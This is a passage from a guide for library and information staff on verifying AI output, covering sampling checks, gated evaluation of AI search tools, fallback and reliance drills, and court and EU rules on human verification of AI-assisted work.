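Suppose a library uses AI to assign subject headings to 10,000 records. If it checks 60 and finds no errors, about 500 records could still be wrong. Checking 300 takes ten hours at two minutes each, while checking all 10,000 takes more than 330 hours. If the sample of 300 contains six errors, between about 70 and 430 records in the batch are probably wrong, and the library can decide whether that is acceptable.

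A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in one type of record. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 records describe works in non-Latin scripts, and the AI gets a third of those wrong and everything else right. A random sample of 60 from the whole batch would contain no errors about 36% of the time. A separate sample of 30 from the non-Latin records would almost certainly include some.

Checking a sample of AI output is enough when the batch is large, each error does little harm, and staff can correct mistakes later. Staff should draw the sample at random and take extra samples wherever they suspect errors. If one error could do serious harm, or the document is short, they should check everything.

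### Choosing a search tool

Libraries often compare products by scoring them on many criteria and adding up the points. Tay's *Better AI Search Rubrics* argues against relying on a single total, because good marks for minor features can hide a tool's failure at its main job. It notes that the ability to find relevant material often makes up only 20% to 25% of the score.

Suppose a library scores tools out of 25 on each of four categories: search results, ease of use, citation export and administration. Tool A gets 5 for search results and 23 in each other category, for a total of 74. Tool B gets 21 for search results and 16 in each other category, for a total of 69, so Tool A wins despite its poor search results.

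Tay would instead set minimum requirements, which he calls gates, and reject any tool that fails one. If the minimum for search results were 13 points, Tool A would fail before anyone added up its total score. He once tested an AI search tool that was obviously worse than an ordinary keyword search, and says a gate would have saved his colleagues from testing it too.

The requirements a tool must meet depend on who will use it. Someone preparing a systematic review needs searches that others can repeat, but an undergraduate looking for three good articles may not. Requirements for privacy, accessibility and licence terms can apply to the whole institution.

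Tay suggests two simple tests of search quality. The first measures recall against a set of known relevant papers, as the librarian did with bed alarms. If 8 of 20 known papers appear in a tool's top 30 results, its recall at that depth is 40%. When a paper is missing, the tester should look up its title in the index the tool searches to see whether the paper is absent or the tool ranked it too low. If the known papers come from a published review, the tool may have found that review and taken papers from its reference list, which makes its recall look better than it is.

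In the second test, which needs no known set, the tester runs a realistic query and counts how many of the top ten results are relevant. This shows whether the results are useful but not what the search missed.

The choice of queries matters in both tests, because easy queries don't distinguish good tools from mediocre ones. Almost any tool can find something relevant on a popular topic with settled vocabulary. Tay recommends including topics that different disciplines describe in different words, and finds that even five well-chosen queries can reveal a lot.

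A small test can wrongly fail a tool whose average score is just above the minimum. If 55% of a tool's results are relevant on average, it has about a one-in-four chance of falling below a 50% minimum on the top ten results for a single query. A narrow failure is therefore a reason to try more queries before rejecting the tool.

Tay argues from reasoning and experience, not from evidence that libraries choose better tools when they use gates. But some of this testing is already in use. In a comment on Tay's *AI academic search needs better frameworks for understanding and evaluation*, a member of the Carnegie Mellon library team says the team has piloted its own framework on subscribed products and used it to decide which AI features to turn on or off.

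A library should keep its test queries and known papers after choosing a tool. Repeating the tests after the supplier changes the model, the index or a content filter could show whether the results have become worse.

### Keeping skills and a fallback

Information professionals can form a first judgement without doing the whole task twice. Before looking at the AI's output, a searcher can write down search terms and a few expected papers, and a cataloguer can choose one main subject heading. An analyst could skim the report and note three things that a good summary must mention, since writing a full summary first would take too long. The forcing experiments did not test this shorter approach.

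AI can act as a second reader in screening. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and suggest that an AI second reviewer could reduce it. At that rate, the person would miss about 13 of 100 relevant studies. If the AI flagged eight of those and the person accepted them on a second look, only five would be lost. The person would also keep using their screening skills, because they would judge every abstract unaided first.

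In its *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, the American Library Association tells libraries to preserve core expertise such as cataloguing and reference work. It does not say how much practice this takes, and there is little evidence on the question. One reasonable plan is for each designated searcher to redo a completed request by hand once a month, without seeing the earlier results, and then check what the new search missed. If the library records recall and time for these searches, it can also see whether unaided skills are declining.

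In a fallback drill, the team spends half a day handling real but non-urgent requests with the AI tool switched off. This tests the staff and may also expose problems in the institution, such as an expired password, a cancelled database subscription, or a procedure that only one person remembers. The drill also shows how much work the team could do in an outage. If requests take 60 minutes by hand instead of 20, staff can complete only a third as many, so they should decide in advance which ones come first. A drill at the Finnish accounting firm might have revealed what the old software did before managers replaced it.

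Managers can also plant errors to see whether staff notice them, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes. They should tell staff that such drills happen, and remove every planted error before the work reaches a reader. A small drill gives only a rough estimate. If staff catch eight of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

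### What professional bodies and courts require

Library associations mostly describe the judgements staff should make rather than prescribing particular checks. ACRL's *AI Competencies for Academic Library Workers* (2025), from the US association for academic libraries, includes the ability to judge whether an AI tool's output is good enough given the risks. *IFLA AI Entry Point for Libraries and AI*, by Cox and De Brasdefer for the international library federation, offers questions for discussion and states that it is not a decision-making tool.

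ALA's guidance recommends that libraries define who reviews AI output and when, what training reviewers need, and what authority they have to reject it. It also recommends keeping ways of searching that don't depend on AI, such as browsing by subject. ALA's council approved the guidance in June 2026 by 114 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to American Libraries' *Council II*.

Flemyng and colleagues allow AI in reviews for Cochrane and its partners if the review authors can show that it won't compromise the review's methods. Authors should report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study qualifies for the review, but generally don't need to report help with spelling. They should give the tool's name and version, the date and purpose of use, and the evidence that it is suitable, and publish their prompts where practical.

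Some courts now hold the person who signs a filing responsible for its citations. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) covers the rules in the Tenth Circuit and Texas, Mondaq's *Ontario's New AI Rules* those in Ontario, and the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) those in Florida.

| Court | Takes effect | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit | 1 January 2027 | A person has verified that authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that each authority supports its proposition |
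| Ontario civil courts | 1 September 2026 | Each authority in the main written argument is genuine and stands for its proposition |
| Florida state courts | 15 June 2026 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Texas state courts | Not final on 1 December 2026 | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |

The Tenth Circuit's requirement applies whether or not a lawyer used AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes it as a rule for filings prepared with AI. The September proposal was limited in that way, but Baker Botts quotes a sentence from the final version that extends the requirement to every brief. A lawyer who read only the news report might wrongly conclude that a brief written without AI was exempt.

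Courts disagree about whether they need special rules on AI. The Fifth Circuit rejected a proposed rule in 2024 and relied on lawyers' existing duties. Florida's Supreme Court barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure requirements because the requirements varied from court to court.

None of the four rules explicitly requires the signer to search for important cases that the filing left out, although the Tenth Circuit's rule refers to lawyers' ethical obligations, which may cover some omissions. National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) supports that court's approach but calls its effect unproven. The effect will be hard to measure because recorded cases of fabricated citations were already falling before the rule began.

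The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*. Makers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, education and the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An ordinary library search tool probably falls outside those areas.

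The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on makers, does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. General warnings have had weak results, which supports that criticism. Someone who knows about automation bias may still not open the sources if they have only four minutes per file.

The Act's rule on AI literacy applies to more libraries. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), they need not guarantee any particular level.

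### When checking costs more than it saves

Checking can use up the time AI saves. In the bed alarm example, the first two checks took 103 minutes. If the librarian could have written an overview of the same studies in two hours, using AI saved her 17 minutes at most. For short factual questions, an ordinary search may often be quicker, as some Helsinki library staff found.

The objection is weaker when a tool makes its evidence easy to see. The law students who reviewed court files with highlighted passages were faster and more accurate, even though their times included checking. It is also unfair to attribute all the reading time to AI, because a careful librarian would have read the main studies anyway. The AI also found four studies that the librarian had missed, which may matter more than the time spent.

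Testing a tool takes time too, and Flemyng and colleagues say that authors must decide whether a pilot is worth the effort. If a pilot takes 30 hours and the tool saves three hours per review, net of checking time, the team recovers that time after ten reviews. A team that does two reviews a year would need five years, by which time the supplier will almost certainly have changed the model.

When there isn't time to check everything, staff can verify the claims that a decision depends on and label the rest as unchecked. For the hospital manager, they would check the claims about falls and search for large trials that the answer left out. The reader can then decide whether to wait for the remaining checks.

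Sometimes it is better not to use AI at all. Staff can check directly in the catalogue whether the library owns a book. Nobody should publish an AI translation of a legal notice if no one available can read the language. A trainee may need to do a search by hand to learn how, even if AI would be faster. ALA advises libraries to delay, limit or refuse a tool if they can't find out what it does with readers' data, and calls a considered decision not to use AI "an affirmative professional choice".

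Searches done without AI also need checking, as Blair and Maron's study shows. For an important search, a librarian working by hand still needs a set of known papers and a second method to check the results.
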